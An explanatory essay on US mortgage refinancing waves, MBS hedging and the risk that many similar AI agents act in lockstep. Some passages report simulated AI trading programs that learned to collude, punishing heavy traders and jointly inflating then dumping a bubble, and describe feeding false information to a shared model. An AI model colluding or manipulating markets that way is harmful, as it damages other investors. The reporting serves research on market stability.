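# AI agents acting in lockstep: what mortgage refinancing shows about identical agents and unstable markets

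## Mortgages, prepayment and hedging: the background

People have begun to let AI agents handle parts of their financial lives. One concern is that many similar agents may all take the same step at once and disturb the market, even if each makes no errors and serves its own client well. The US mortgage market offers a close precedent. Homeowners refinance in waves, and some investors in their mortgages buy or sell bonds in response. Understanding this precedent requires a few ideas from bond finance, starting with the loan itself.

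### The loan and the right to repay it early

The standard American home loan is a fixed-rate mortgage, usually for thirty years. The borrower pays the same amount every month, part interest and part repayment of the balance, and the interest rate does not change after signing. The size of the payment therefore depends heavily on when the borrower signs. According to Ginnie Mae's *Global Markets Analysis Report* (2026), the thirty-year rate fell to a record low of 2.7 percent in January 2021 and reached a high of 7.8 percent in October 2023. On a $300,000 loan, the monthly payment is about $1,217 at the lower rate and about $2,160 at the higher one.

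The borrower may also repay the whole balance early, usually without a penalty. Homeowners do this when they sell the house or refinance, which means paying off the old loan with a new one at a lower rate. The right to repay early is called the prepayment option. It is an option in the financial sense, a right without an obligation, and borrowers tend to use it when it saves them money. A homeowner who signed at 7.8 percent and later sees an offer of 6.5 percent can cut the monthly payment by roughly $260, before fees. If rates rise instead, a homeowner with a 2.7 percent loan keeps it.

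Both decisions hurt the lender. Borrowers repay early when the lender can only relend the money at a lower rate, and late when the lender could have earned more elsewhere.

### Mortgage-backed securities and their holders

Banks and mortgage companies make the loans but don't keep most of them. According to Ginnie Mae, in the first quarter of 2026 lenders kept about 28 percent of new first mortgages on their own books and put about 64 percent into pools backed by one of three agencies. A pool combines many similar loans, and investors buy shares in it. Each share is a mortgage-backed security (MBS), a tradable claim on the borrowers' payments, including early repayments.

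The three agencies are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress chartered to support home lending, and Ginnie Mae, a government corporation that backs pools of federally insured loans. All three guarantee that investors will get their money even if borrowers default. The guarantee removes most of the credit risk, but investors still don't know when borrowers will repay. Single-family MBS from the three agencies totaled $9.29 trillion at the end of June 2026, and agency MBS make up a little under a quarter of the Bloomberg index that investors commonly use as a benchmark for US bonds.

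Who owns these securities matters as much as how many there are, because some owners adjust their portfolios whenever interest rates move and others sit still. Malz, Schaumburg and colleagues (2014), in *Convexity Event Risks in a Rising Interest Rate Environment*, a post by staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, sorted them in this way. Among the holders who hedge seldom or never they put the Federal Reserve itself, foreign sovereign wealth funds, banks, and mutual funds whose managers are judged against an MBS index. The active hedgers in their account are:

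- Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which keep some MBS as investments of their own.
- Real estate investment trusts (REITs), which in this market are companies that buy MBS largely with borrowed money.
- Mortgage servicers, the firms that collect the monthly payments for a fee. A servicer owns the right to that fee and need not own any MBS, but the fee stops when the borrower refinances, so it faces much the same risk.

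Investors who do not hedge hold far more. The Federal Reserve had $1.95 trillion of agency MBS at the end of June 2026. Ginnie Mae's breakdown by type of owner covers all agency debt, a somewhat wider class than MBS. It shows that commercial banks held $2.4 trillion in the first quarter of 2026 and foreign investors held $1.4 trillion. Among the hedgers, the government-sponsored enterprises, which include Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, held $306 billion and the REITs held $270 billion, together about 5 percent of the total. That share probably understates the hedgers because it leaves out servicing rights, and the two groups are not clearly separated. CFA Institute (2013), a body for investment professionals, judged that "a large percentage of buyers" need to hedge.

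The hedgers' share is also growing again. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac held $104.56 billion of agency MBS at the end of November 2025, up 44 percent in two months (Bancroft, 2025, *GSEs Growing Retained MBS Holdings in 4Q25*). Their holdings doubled in the second half of 2025, before President Trump directed them to buy $200 billion more (Hollier, 2026, *Fannie and Freddie MBS Portfolios Balloon in 4Q*). In January 2026, their regulator raised the ceiling on each company's holdings from $40 billion to $225 billion, according to the trade publication Inside Mortgage Finance.

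### Duration

Bond prices fall when interest rates rise, because buyers can get a better rate on new bonds and will pay less for an old bond's fixed payments. A bond's duration is roughly the percentage by which its price drops when its yield (the yearly return to someone who buys at today's price) rises by one percentage point.

Suppose two simple bonds each make a single payment of $100, one in a year and the other in ten years. If yields rise from 4 percent to 5 percent, the one-year bond falls from $96.15 to $95.24, or about 1 percent, and the ten-year bond falls from $67.56 to $61.39, or about 9 percent. A change in rates matters more the longer an investor has to wait for the money, so the first bond has a duration of about 1 and the second a duration of about 9.

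The waiting time for an ordinary government bond is known in advance, but for an MBS it depends on how quickly homeowners repay their mortgages, which changes with interest rates.

### Negative convexity

The table below shows how this affects prices. The Treasury is a ten-year US government bond with a 4.5 percent coupon, close to the market yield of 4.47 percent at the end of June 2026. Its prices are calculated with the standard bond formula. The MBS figures come from a teaching example by GFMI, a financial training firm. Both securities start at a price of 100.

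| | Rates one point lower | Rates unchanged | Rates one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year Treasury | 108.4 | 100 | 92.4 |
| MBS | 102.5 | 100 | 92.2 |

When rates rise, the Treasury and the MBS lose almost the same amount. When rates fall, the Treasury gains more than 8 percent and the MBS only 2.5 percent, because of the prepayment option. Investors will pay well over 100 for a Treasury with an above-market coupon, since the government will keep paying that coupon for ten years, but they will not pay much over 100 for a claim on mortgages that the borrowers may pay off at 100 next month.

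The same numbers give a rough duration for each one-point rise in rates. When rates rise from one point below the starting level to the starting level, the Treasury loses 7.7 percent and the MBS 2.4 percent. When they rise another point, the Treasury loses 7.6 percent and the MBS 7.8 percent. The Treasury's duration barely changes, while that of the MBS more than triples. This pattern, in which duration shrinks when rates fall and grows when they rise, is called negative convexity. Investors would prefer the opposite, because an MBS behaves somewhat like a short-term bond when rates fall and somewhat like a long-term bond when they rise.

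How far duration moves depends on how strongly borrowers respond. As mortgage rates fell to successive record lows in 2020, annual prepayments across agency pools doubled from 15 to 30 percent of the outstanding balance, according to MSCI's *Can MBS Duration Turn Negative?* (2020). Leaving scheduled repayments aside, 44 percent of a pool remains after five years if borrowers prepay 15 percent a year, compared with 17 percent if they prepay 30 percent.

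Malz and colleagues point out that negative convexity is greatest when current mortgage rates are close to the rates in the pool, because a small move then decides whether refinancing is worthwhile. It fades once rates have moved far away in either direction. In June 2026 the effect was weaker for much of the market, because the average coupon on outstanding Ginnie Mae securities was 4.13 percent while newly issued ones yielded 5.36 percent, so many borrowers had nothing to gain from a new loan.

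### What a hedger buys and sells

Some investors need to limit changes in their duration. A REIT that has borrowed most of its money could lose its own capital if prices fell modestly. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac fund their portfolios with debt, and they want their assets and debts to respond to interest rates by similar amounts. These investors set a target for the whole portfolio's sensitivity to interest rates and trade to stay near it. This is called duration hedging.

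For example, a fund owns $100 million of MBS with a duration of 5 and is comfortable with that duration. It would lose about $5 million if rates rose by one percentage point.

Suppose rates fall, homeowners start to refinance, and the duration of the MBS drops to 3. The fund's sensitivity is now $3 million per point, $2 million short of its target. It can make up the difference by buying $25 million of ten-year Treasuries with a duration of 8, since 8 percent of $25 million is $2 million.

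Suppose instead that rates rise, few homeowners refinance, and duration lengthens to 7. The fund's sensitivity to rates is now $2 million too high, so it sells $25 million of Treasuries to offset the excess. If it owns none, it can borrow some and sell those.

In both cases the hedger trades in the direction the market has already moved, buying bonds after their prices have risen and selling after they have fallen. If enough hedging happens at the same time, the trades can push rates further in the same direction and make more hedging necessary.

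Hedgers often use interest rate swaps instead of Treasuries. In a swap, two parties agree to exchange interest payments on a notional sum, say $25 million, for a set number of years. One pays a fixed rate set at the start, and the other pays a floating rate that follows short-term rates. The $25 million never changes hands. The party that receives the fixed rate is in much the same position as someone who has borrowed short-term to buy a bond. If it has locked in 4 percent for ten years and the going rate for such swaps then drops to 3 percent, its contract is worth about $2.1 million. So a hedger who needs more duration after rates fall agrees to receive fixed, and one who has too much after rates rise agrees to pay fixed. The hedger doesn't need the cash that buying Treasuries would take. Swaps can still affect interest rates in much the same way as Treasury trades, because the dealer on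 the other side will usually want to cover its own position in the bond market.

### Principals, agents and AI

Much of this activity is already delegated. A homeowner may ask a mortgage broker to find a cheaper loan, and a pension fund pays a manager to look after its bonds. A delegated agent is software, or a professional, that decides or acts on behalf of one person or firm, which economists call the principal. (Lenders also use that word for the sum a borrower owes.) Much of the economic theory of principals and agents is about how to keep the agent loyal, but the mortgage market raises a problem that remains even when every agent is loyal and competent.

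Consumer AI agents have moved into this role quickly. In September 2025, OpenAI was still training its ChatGPT Agent to refuse bank transfers, according to *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025). By November 2026, ChatGPT had a Wallet feature that lets its agents make purchases for the user (Bonk, 2026, *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*). Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents a personal agent that fills in forms, negotiates and works to lower bills, and that asks its user before buying anything. Users can also share their balances, investments and mortgage details with Muse, Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*. Hong also describes a German bank, Scalable Capital, that lets ChatGPT, Claude and Grok place trades with the customer's approval, but not make payments or withdrawals. The largest American banks are more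 restrictive. JPMorgan, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab let authorized connections read account data but bar outside agents from moving funds, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Some customers give their agents a password anyway, against the banks' terms (CBS News, *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*), and smaller banks are starting to give agents access (Yang, *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*).

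An agent with these powers could plausibly watch mortgage rates every day, compare offers and fill in most of an application, leaving the homeowner little to do but agree. That would serve any one household well. A hedger who keeps a portfolio at its target duration also does what the client asked. But when homeowners refinance, the duration of the hedger's portfolio shortens, and the hedger's trades in response affect the interest rates that everyone faces. Can agents that each serve one client well make a market worse for everyone, including their own clients?

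## What it means for agents to act in lockstep

Agents act in lockstep when many of them take the same action at about the same time, without coordinating, because they apply similar rules to the same signal. In the mortgage market, the signal might be a drop in the thirty-year rate from 7 percent to 6 percent, and the rule might be to refinance if the savings will cover the fees within two years. If a million agents apply that rule on the morning of the drop, lenders receive a million applications that day.

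Markets differ in how close together the actions must be to cause trouble. Lenders and bond dealers can handle a million refinancings over a year far more easily than a million in a week.

### Imitation, contagion and collusion

Lockstep, imitation, contagion and collusion have different causes and different remedies. Lockstep can look like the other three from the outside because they all end with many people doing the same thing.

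Imitation means that an agent acts because it has seen others act. For example, an investor may buy a stock only because friends are buying it. An agent in lockstep would act the same way even if it couldn't see the others, so hiding agents' trades from one another would stop imitation but not lockstep.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes contagion, in which one failure causes the next, from common exposure, in which the same shock hits many institutions at once. Contagion occurs, for example, when a bank defaults on a debt to a second bank and causes it to fail too. Lockstep is closer to common exposure, although it can start a contagion if the agents' combined trades push a price far enough to ruin someone.

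Collusion, in which agents coordinate for joint gain, is harder to separate from lockstep because software can collude without communicating. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a few large speculators know what an asset is worth. If they compete, each trades heavily, the price moves quickly toward the true value, and little profit remains. If they all trade more lightly, each earns more in the long run. In the simulation, the speculators are reinforcement-learning programs, which try actions and come to favor the ones that have brought high rewards. Nobody told the programs to cooperate and they could not communicate, but they ended up trading lightly and earning more than they would have under competition.

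The programs learned to avoid heavy trading in two ways. When other people's random trading was light, they learned to punish any program that traded too heavily. Its trades moved the price past a threshold, and the rest then traded heavily too, which cut everyone's profits. When random trading was heavy, the programs held back without this threat. Their own heavy trading gave erratic results, so each program abandoned it after some large losses and never learned how profitable it really was. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls the punishing behavior "artificial intelligence" and the faulty learning "artificial stupidity". In a follow-up project, Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, reports that programs able to plan ahead learned to inflate a bubble together and then sell out together, at the expense of investors who chase rising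 prices.

Collusion by punishment is clearly not lockstep, because it needs a few traders who are each large enough to notice and hurt the others. A million homeowners can't punish a neighbor for refinancing. Collusion through faulty learning is a borderline case. Those programs behave alike because they learn in the same way from the same market. Dou and colleagues gave them all the same algorithm and settings, and think this makes collusion easier but isn't necessary for it. Unlike an agent that refinances at the right moment, though, a speculator that never learns the value of heavier trading passes up profit it could have had.

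### Where the sameness comes from

Agents that never communicate can still behave alike, for any of these reasons:

- They all reach the correct answer. If a problem has one best solution, competent agents will find it however they work.
- They share a model. Agents that run on the same language model may have the same habits and make the same errors.
- They share data. Different models that read the same news feed or credit score may draw the same conclusion from it, right or wrong.
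- They share an automatic trigger, such as a rule to sell when volatility passes a set level. The agents may disagree about everything else and still sell together.

Agents form a monoculture only if they are built on one or a few underlying models, but agents built on different models can still act in lockstep if they all reach the correct answer. Refinancing is mostly a matter of reaching that answer. If a homeowner can save $260 a month, as in the earlier example, and the fees come to $6,000, the new loan pays for itself in about 23 months. An agent from OpenAI, an agent from Meta and a human accountant will all get 23 months. They may disagree about how long the family will stay in the house, but using a greater variety of models would do little to spread out their decisions.

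Much of the research on identical agents is about monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. People usually worry that a hidden flaw would hit all of them at once, much as one disease can destroy a field of identical crops. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that monoculture can do harm even without such a failure. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate shared algorithm. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing the remaining candidate it ranks highest.

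Suppose, for example, that one of ten candidates is excellent and the other nine are equally ordinary. A firm's own evaluator puts the excellent one at the top half of the time, and the algorithm does so 65 percent of the time. When either of them misses, the excellent candidate lands at random in one of the other nine places. Each firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate is then:

| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
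|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 37.7% | 33.9% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 48.9% | 34.4% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does. But if both firms choose it, each has a 34.4 percent chance, compared with 37.7 percent if both had kept their own evaluators. When the algorithm is shared, the firm that hires second gets the runner-up from a list that may already have been wrong about the first hire, rather than a fresh opinion from a separate evaluator.

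*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) puts a limit on this kind of loss. Firms that choose for themselves get at least half the total value of the best possible arrangement, as long as each source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than wrongly. In the example above, they get about 83 percent. The limit is reassuring for hiring, where a candidate's value doesn't depend on who else is hiring, but it does not cover markets in which the agents' own choices move prices.

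Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, compared several ways AI agents can be alike when they manage money for many clients in a simulated stock market. Severe market-wide selling did not increase when more of the agents ran on the same model. Agents with the same opinions mostly moved money from one stock to another, which caused crowding in individual stocks but little selling overall. The market-wide selling came from automatic triggers that cut clients' holdings after volatility rose or losses mounted. Agents that checked these triggers every day and traded at once caused worst-case drops 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as those caused by a conventional automated adviser that held the same opinions but reviewed its clients once a month on staggered dates.

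A shared model did matter when it failed. Feeding false information for five days to a provider that served 80 percent of the agents pushed the market down by about 1.05 percent, compared with 0.19 percent when the provider was one of ten with equal shares. Kohli assumed that half of the agents follow a volatility rule and 30 percent follow a loss rule, so automatic triggers had a large role from the start. The simulation is better evidence that the sources of sameness have different effects than of the size of those effects in practice.

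Similar circumstances can also make agents act alike. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, traders from different model families still behaved similarly, mainly because they all started with the same cash and holdings and reached their limits at about the same time. Similarly, the same drop in mortgage rates makes refinancing worthwhile for many people who borrowed at the October 2023 peak.

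### How many independent decision-makers there are

To calculate the combined effect of this similarity, suppose there are N agents, and each one's behavior varies around its usual level with variance σ². Let ρ be the average correlation between pairs of agents, so ρ is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they always move together.

The variance of their average behavior is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances, each equal to σ². There are N(N−1) covariances, counting each pair in both orders, and they average ρσ². So:

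Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N² = (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The part of the variance that is divided by N shrinks toward zero as the number of agents grows. The other part, ρσ², does not depend on N, so adding agents cannot bring the variance below it.

Fully independent agents would have no such floor, and the variance of their average would be σ²/N. The effective number of independent decision-makers is the number of fully independent agents that would produce the same variance as the actual, correlated population:

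Effective number = N / [1 + (N−1)ρ]

For a large population, this is close to 1/ρ. A million agents with a correlation of 0.5 vary as much as 2 independent ones, and so would a billion. With a correlation of 0.01, a million agents vary as much as about 100 independent ones.

Suppose each of a million agents refinances its client's loan in 2 percent of months. The average is 20,000 refinancings a month in every row of this table, but the typical swing around that average (the standard deviation) differs greatly from row to row.

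| Correlation | Effective number of agents | Typical monthly swing in refinancings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 140 |
| 0.01 | about 100 | 14,000 |
| 0.5 | about 2 | 99,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 140,000 |

Small correlations cause most of the damage. A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice when comparing two households, but it makes the swings a hundred times larger than with independent agents. Using measured correlations between language models, Kohli estimates that the opinions of today's consumer investment agents are equivalent to those of about 2 independent investors, and that perfect diversity among providers would raise this only to 3.5.

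An average correlation can also hide the danger, because agents may look independent until a large signal arrives. In most months few borrowers can gain by refinancing, and those who refinance have their own reasons, such as a divorce or a better credit score. When rates drop by a full point, most agents conclude at the same time that refinancing is worthwhile. Kohli's simulation had a similar pattern. Letting agents manage 15 percent of the market raised its yearly volatility only from 19.5 to 19.7 percent, which a regulator watching volatility alone would barely notice. But in the worst one percent of five-day periods, the agents' own trades pushed prices down by more than 2 percent.

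### Why no agent makes a mistake

A choice is individually rational if no other choice would serve the principal better, given what everyone else is doing. This is easy to check for a homeowner's agent, because one loan has no visible effect on interest rates. A $300,000 mortgage is about one part in 31 million of the $9.29 trillion in single-family agency MBS. If the agent waited a month to avoid adding to a wave of refinancing, the homeowner would lose about $260 and rates would be the same.

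Every other agent in the wave can make the same calculation and get the same result. But a million such loans total $300 billion, about 3 percent of the market, and the investors who hedge those mortgages have to respond. Economists call this effect on investors an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who had no part in it. Each agent's share of it is far too small to affect that agent's decision.

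An auditor who examined the agents one at a time would therefore approve all of them. Better agents would not solve the problem either. Even an agent that predicted the whole wave would refinance, since holding back would not stop it. The prediction might change when the agent refinances, though, because what a million others do can greatly affect its client.

### Crowding and runs

Sometimes an action becomes less attractive when others take it too. The standard example is El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. In the version taught by Complexity Explorer, an education site, each of a hundred people wants to go only if the crowd will be no larger than about 60, the number who fit comfortably. No forecast can be right if everyone uses it. If all hundred people expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes.

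Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning, Bounded Rationality and the Bar Problem*, showed that people in this position are bound to form different expectations. The group reaches a stable pattern even though individual beliefs keep changing. Refinancing may be a little like this when lenders are short of staff. If a wave of applications means long delays or higher fees, an agent might do better to wait until it passes.

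In other cases, an action becomes more urgent when others take it. A bank lends out most of its deposits and can't repay everyone at once, so a depositor who expects others to withdraw has a reason to withdraw before them.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, applied a model of such runs to a market with both human and AI investors. An investor who runs neither gains nor loses. An investor who stays pays a cost c and receives b only if the system survives. The system fails if the share of investors who run is greater than its resilience, θ. An investor on the borderline between running and staying treats every share from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. For that investor, the chance of survival is θ, so staying is worth bθ − c on average. The borderline is where this equals zero, at θ = c/b.

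If staying costs 4 and survival pays 10, for example, the borderline is 0.4. A system with a resilience of 0.35 could survive losing 35 percent of its investors. But 0.35 is below the borderline, so investors with accurate information about the system's condition all leave, and it fails.

The model assumes, but does not test, that AI investors are better informed, more alike in their information and faster. More accurate private information does not move the borderline, but it makes behavior near it more abrupt, so that almost all investors stay if resilience is just above 0.4 and run if it is just below. Information that all investors share can let them coordinate, to the point where either a run or calm is possible in the same conditions. Speed makes the system more fragile. Suppose that humans who try to leave succeed 80 percent of the time and AI agents always succeed. The borderline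 is 0.32 with humans alone and 0.36 if half of the investors are AI agents, so a system with a resilience of 0.34 goes from safe to unsafe.

Hedgers in the mortgage market are more like depositors in a bank run than like people choosing a bar. After rates fall, they all need to buy bonds, and each purchase raises the price for those who have yet to buy, so a hedger who expects the others to buy wants to go first. Any plan to spread agents out over time has to account for this, because an agent that waits during a run helps the market at its client's expense. When the problem is crowding, an agent can help its own client by acting when others don't.

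### When moving together does no harm

Joint behavior is often harmless. If a million agents see a forecast of rain and remind their principals to take an umbrella, nobody is worse off. It can also help a market. When a company admits to fraud, its share price should fall, and it reaches the right level sooner if agents all sell at once.

Ross and colleagues tested both useful and harmful lockstep in a simulated market, where the true value of an asset jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Some traders were language models that received the same estimate of the true value, and the rest bought and sold at random. The more language models there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary, which claimed that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. In a market of only language models, the price strayed five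 to seven times as far from the true value as it did with only random traders.

When mortgage rates fall, homeowners can get a cheaper loan whatever the cause. The fall is less clear as a signal for the bond market, because part of it may reflect a weaker economy and part may come from hedgers who bought bonds in response to the last round of refinancing. An agent that watches only the rate will respond to both parts in the same way.

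## Why homeowners refinance in waves, and what has slowed them

In the earlier example, the savings from refinancing from 7.8 to 6.5 percent covered the $6,000 in fees within 23 months. That calculation leaves out possible future changes in rates. If rates fall to 5.5 percent a year later, the homeowner will have to pay another $6,000 to get the lower rate, and would have been better off waiting and paying the fees once.

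### When a single borrower should refinance

The prepayment option has value even while the borrower isn't using it, because rates may fall further. A borrower who refinances trades the old option for a new one that is worth less, since it pays off only if rates fall well below the new, lower rate. The interest savings therefore have to cover both the fees and the lost option value.

Agarwal, Driscoll and Laibson (2008), in *Optimal Mortgage Refinancing*, derived an exact formula for the point at which they do. The borrower should refinance once the market rate is below the loan's rate by at least:

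Threshold = [φ + W(−e^(−φ))] / ψ

where ψ = √(2(δ+λ)) / σ and φ = 1 + ψ(δ+λ)(κ/M) / (1−τ)

The inputs are:

- M, the remaining balance, and κ, the cost of refinancing, including the borrower's time.
- σ, the standard deviation of yearly changes in the mortgage rate.
- δ, the rate at which the borrower discounts future money.
- λ, the rate at which the loan shrinks anyway, through the chance of moving, scheduled repayments and inflation.
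- τ, the borrower's tax rate, or zero for someone who doesn't deduct mortgage interest.

W is the Lambert W function, which most mathematical software can compute. For people without such software, Agarwal and colleagues also give an approximation, the square-root rule:

Threshold ≈ √[ σ × (κ/M)/(1−τ) × √(2(δ+λ)) ]

For the $300,000 loan at 7.8 percent, with thirty years left and no tax deduction, refinancing costs 2 percent of the balance, so κ/M is 0.02. Agarwal and colleagues use a discount rate of 5 percent, a σ of 0.0109, a 10 percent yearly chance of moving and 3 percent inflation. The last two, plus a little under 1 percent for scheduled repayments, make λ about 0.138. The inner square root is √(2 × 0.188), or 0.613, and the threshold is √(0.0109 × 0.02 × 0.613), or 1.16 percentage points. The exact formula gives 1.30 points, so the offer of 6.5 percent is only just low enough to justify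 refinancing.

A borrower who wanted only to recover the $6,000 in fees would refinance much sooner, once the rate had fallen by 0.38 points to about 7.4 percent. At that point the expected savings, discounted to today, cover the fees. The other 0.92 points of the 1.30-point drop reflect the value of waiting.

The table shows how the threshold for this loan changes with the cost of refinancing. All thresholds are in percentage points.

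| Cost of refinancing | Exact rule | Square-root rule | Break-even rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 0.38 |
| $1,500 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| $375 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

The threshold is roughly proportional to the square root of the cost, so cutting the cost to a quarter halves the threshold. Even a borrower who pays only $375 should not refinance after a small drop in the rate.

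The formula assumes that mortgage rates are as likely to rise as to fall from any level, and that the borrower doesn't mind risk. A cautious borrower would probably lock in savings a little earlier. Some of the other simplifications seem to matter less. Agarwal and colleagues compared their thresholds with those from an older model that tracks the shrinking balance month by month, and the two sets differed by 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) or less.

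Few borrowers have received this advice. Agarwal and colleagues checked 25 popular books and websites, and none mentioned the value of waiting. Most offered some version of the break-even test. Following that test is expensive because each refinancing saves just enough to cover its own cost. Agarwal and colleagues estimate the expected loss on a $250,000 loan at about $49,000 in today's money.

### How one rule produces a wave

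Suppose a million households have the loan in the example and follow the exact rule. None of them refinances as the market rate drops from 7.8 percent to 6.6 percent, but all of them do when it falls another tenth of a point, to 6.5 percent.

Afterward, all of these households have 6.5 percent loans, and none will refinance again until the rate has fallen by more than another point. If the rate rises to 8 percent and returns to 6.5 percent, none of them refinance. Refinancing therefore depends on the past path of rates as well as their current level. *Mortgage Prepayment and Path-Dependent Effects of Monetary Policy* (Berger, Milbradt and colleagues, 2021) summarizes that path by the share of loans with a rate above the current market rate. In US data from 1992 to 2017, this share captured 92.5 percent of the variation in total prepayment that could be explained by the full distribution of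 gaps between loan rates and the market rate.

Real households are less alike than the million in the example, so they reach the point where refinancing is worthwhile at different times as rates fall. They borrowed at different times, so their rates differ. *Mortgage-Backed Securities* (Fuster, Lucca and Vickery, 2022) reports that in March 2021 about 45 percent of the balance of agency MBS carried coupons of 2.5 percent or less, while 18 percent carried 4 percent or more. Smaller loans need a larger drop in rates, because part of the cost of refinancing is the same for every loan. With costs of $2,000 plus 1 percent of the balance, Agarwal and colleagues calculate a threshold of 1.07 points for a $1 million loan and 1.93 points for a $100,000 loan. Families that expect to move soon should also wait for a larger drop than families that plan to stay.

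Borrowers also differ in the mistakes they make. Agarwal, Rosen and Yao (2016), in *Why Do Borrowers Make Mortgage Refinancing Mistakes?*, found that about 57 percent of borrowers refinanced suboptimally. Half of all borrowers chose the wrong rate, 17 percent waited too long, and 10 percent did both.

Lenders spread out the wave further. They have to check each application, and Fuster and colleagues report that lenders typically guarantee the agreed rate for 30 to 90 days while they do so. Lenders also can't hire and train staff quickly. If they can process 250,000 applications a month and a million arrive at once, the last borrower waits four months. A lender with a long queue also has little reason to undercut its competitors. Mortgage rates may then fall by less than bond yields, leaving some borrowers short of their thresholds until the queue clears.

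### The waves since 1992

The main American waves came in 1992–93, 1998, 2001–03 and 2020–21, after mortgage rates fell. The speed of a wave is usually given as an annual prepayment rate, the share of the balance that borrowers would pay off early if the current pace lasted a year. Fuster and colleagues show that this rate reached about 55 percent for thirty-year loans in agency MBS during the 2003 wave, equivalent to about 6.4 percent of the balance every month.

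The 2020 wave also set a record. Together with a boom in house prices, it led to around $4 trillion of new mortgages. By March 2021, pools no more than a year old made up 42 percent of the agency MBS balance. But the 2020 wave was slower than the 2003 wave. The median pool was then prepaying at an annual rate of about 28 percent.

A large rate gap does not guarantee a wave. In 2008, the average borrower's rate was about as far above the market rate as in 2003, yet annual prepayment was only about 10 percent. House prices were falling, and many borrowers no longer had enough equity, income or credit to qualify for a new loan. *Macroeconomic Driven Prepayment Risk* (Chernov, Dunn and Longstaff, 2017) models such changes as a factor that makes borrowers across the market more or less responsive to the same incentive.

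When rates hit their lowest level in years, however, news coverage leads more people to refinance at any given rate gap. It gives households with different loans a reason to look at their mortgages in the same month. Mortgage analysts call this the media effect, and Fuster and colleagues consider it prominent in 2002–03 and a possible contributor in 2020.

### The S-curve and burnout

Investors in MBS need to predict prepayment, so they plot it against the rate gap, which gives a roughly S-shaped curve. Prepayment is low when borrowers have below-market rates, since most who repay early are moving house. It climbs steeply once refinancing starts to save money, then levels off far below 100 percent.

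Berger and colleagues measured this curve using individual American loans from 2005 to 2017, linked to the borrowers' credit records. They sorted the loans by rate gap and adjusted for credit score, home equity, the age of the loan and lasting differences between borrowers. Prepayment rose sharply as the gap went from zero to one point, then stayed at about 2 percent a month for all larger gaps, even for borrowers paying three points too much. At 2 percent a month, it takes almost three years for half of the borrowers to prepay.

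Difficulty getting a new loan doesn't explain the shape of the curve at the largest gaps. Berger and colleagues found the same shape when they kept only borrowers with credit scores above 650 and loans below 65 percent of the home's value, and dropped the years 2007 to 2011. Small savings don't explain it either. Among loans with rates more than three points above the market rate that borrowers did not prepay, the median borrower was giving up $2,050 a year, with about 21 years left on the loan.

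The S-curve for a whole pool of mortgages bends down again at very large gaps, which investors call burnout. Suppose half of a pool's borrowers refinance at a rate of 10 percent a month and the other half at 1 percent. The pool loses 5.5 percent of its loans a month at first. After a year, most of the quick borrowers have left and the pool loses 3.2 percent a month, and after two years it loses 1.8 percent. The pool's rate falls even though each borrower's rate stays the same, because most of those who remain are slow to refinance.

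Burnout can't explain all of the inaction, because the plateau at 2 percent remained after Berger and colleagues adjusted for differences between borrowers. People can also act faster than that, since the market as a whole moved three times as fast in 2003.

### Borrowers who do nothing

It is hard to tell whether a homeowner who doesn't refinance is making a mistake, since the bank might refuse or the family might be about to move. To address this, Keys, Pope and Pope (2014), in *Failure to Refinance*, narrowed a random sample of about a million American mortgages from December 2010 to borrowers who had good credit when they took out the loan, had never paid late, and owed less than 90 percent of the home's current value on all their loans combined. This left about 376,000 households, to which they applied the square-root rule, assuming a 10 percent yearly chance of moving and a market rate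 of 4.3 percent.

About 20 percent of these households should have refinanced but had not. The median household in this group was losing $160 a month, or about $11,500 in today's money after allowing for fees, taxes and the chance of moving. Mortgage rates fell to 3.35 percent by late 2012, but 40 percent of the group still had the same loan that December.

Keys and colleagues could not see current incomes or credit scores, so some of these people may have been unable to refinance. Job losses don't seem to be the main reason, though, since the share who failed to refinance was 19 percent in the counties with the lowest unemployment and 20.2 percent in those with the highest. The square-root rule also requires a slightly smaller rate drop than the exact rule, so the count probably includes some borrowers who were right to wait.

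Keys and colleagues also studied borrowers who were certain to qualify for a new loan. In 2011, a nonprofit lender in Chicago wrote to 446 clients it had already approved, offering to refinance them at 4.7 percent with nothing to pay up front, and 84 percent did not respond. The lender offered 3.99 percent to 140 households in 2012, and about 24 percent accepted. In 2013 it offered 4 percent to 193 households, and 13 percent accepted.

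After the last campaign, researchers reached 32 of the people who had not refinanced. Up to a quarter had never opened the letter. Of those who had, about a third meant to call but hadn't got around to it, and another third thought the savings were too small. The survey is tiny, but the answers suggest that many people never made a decision about the offer.

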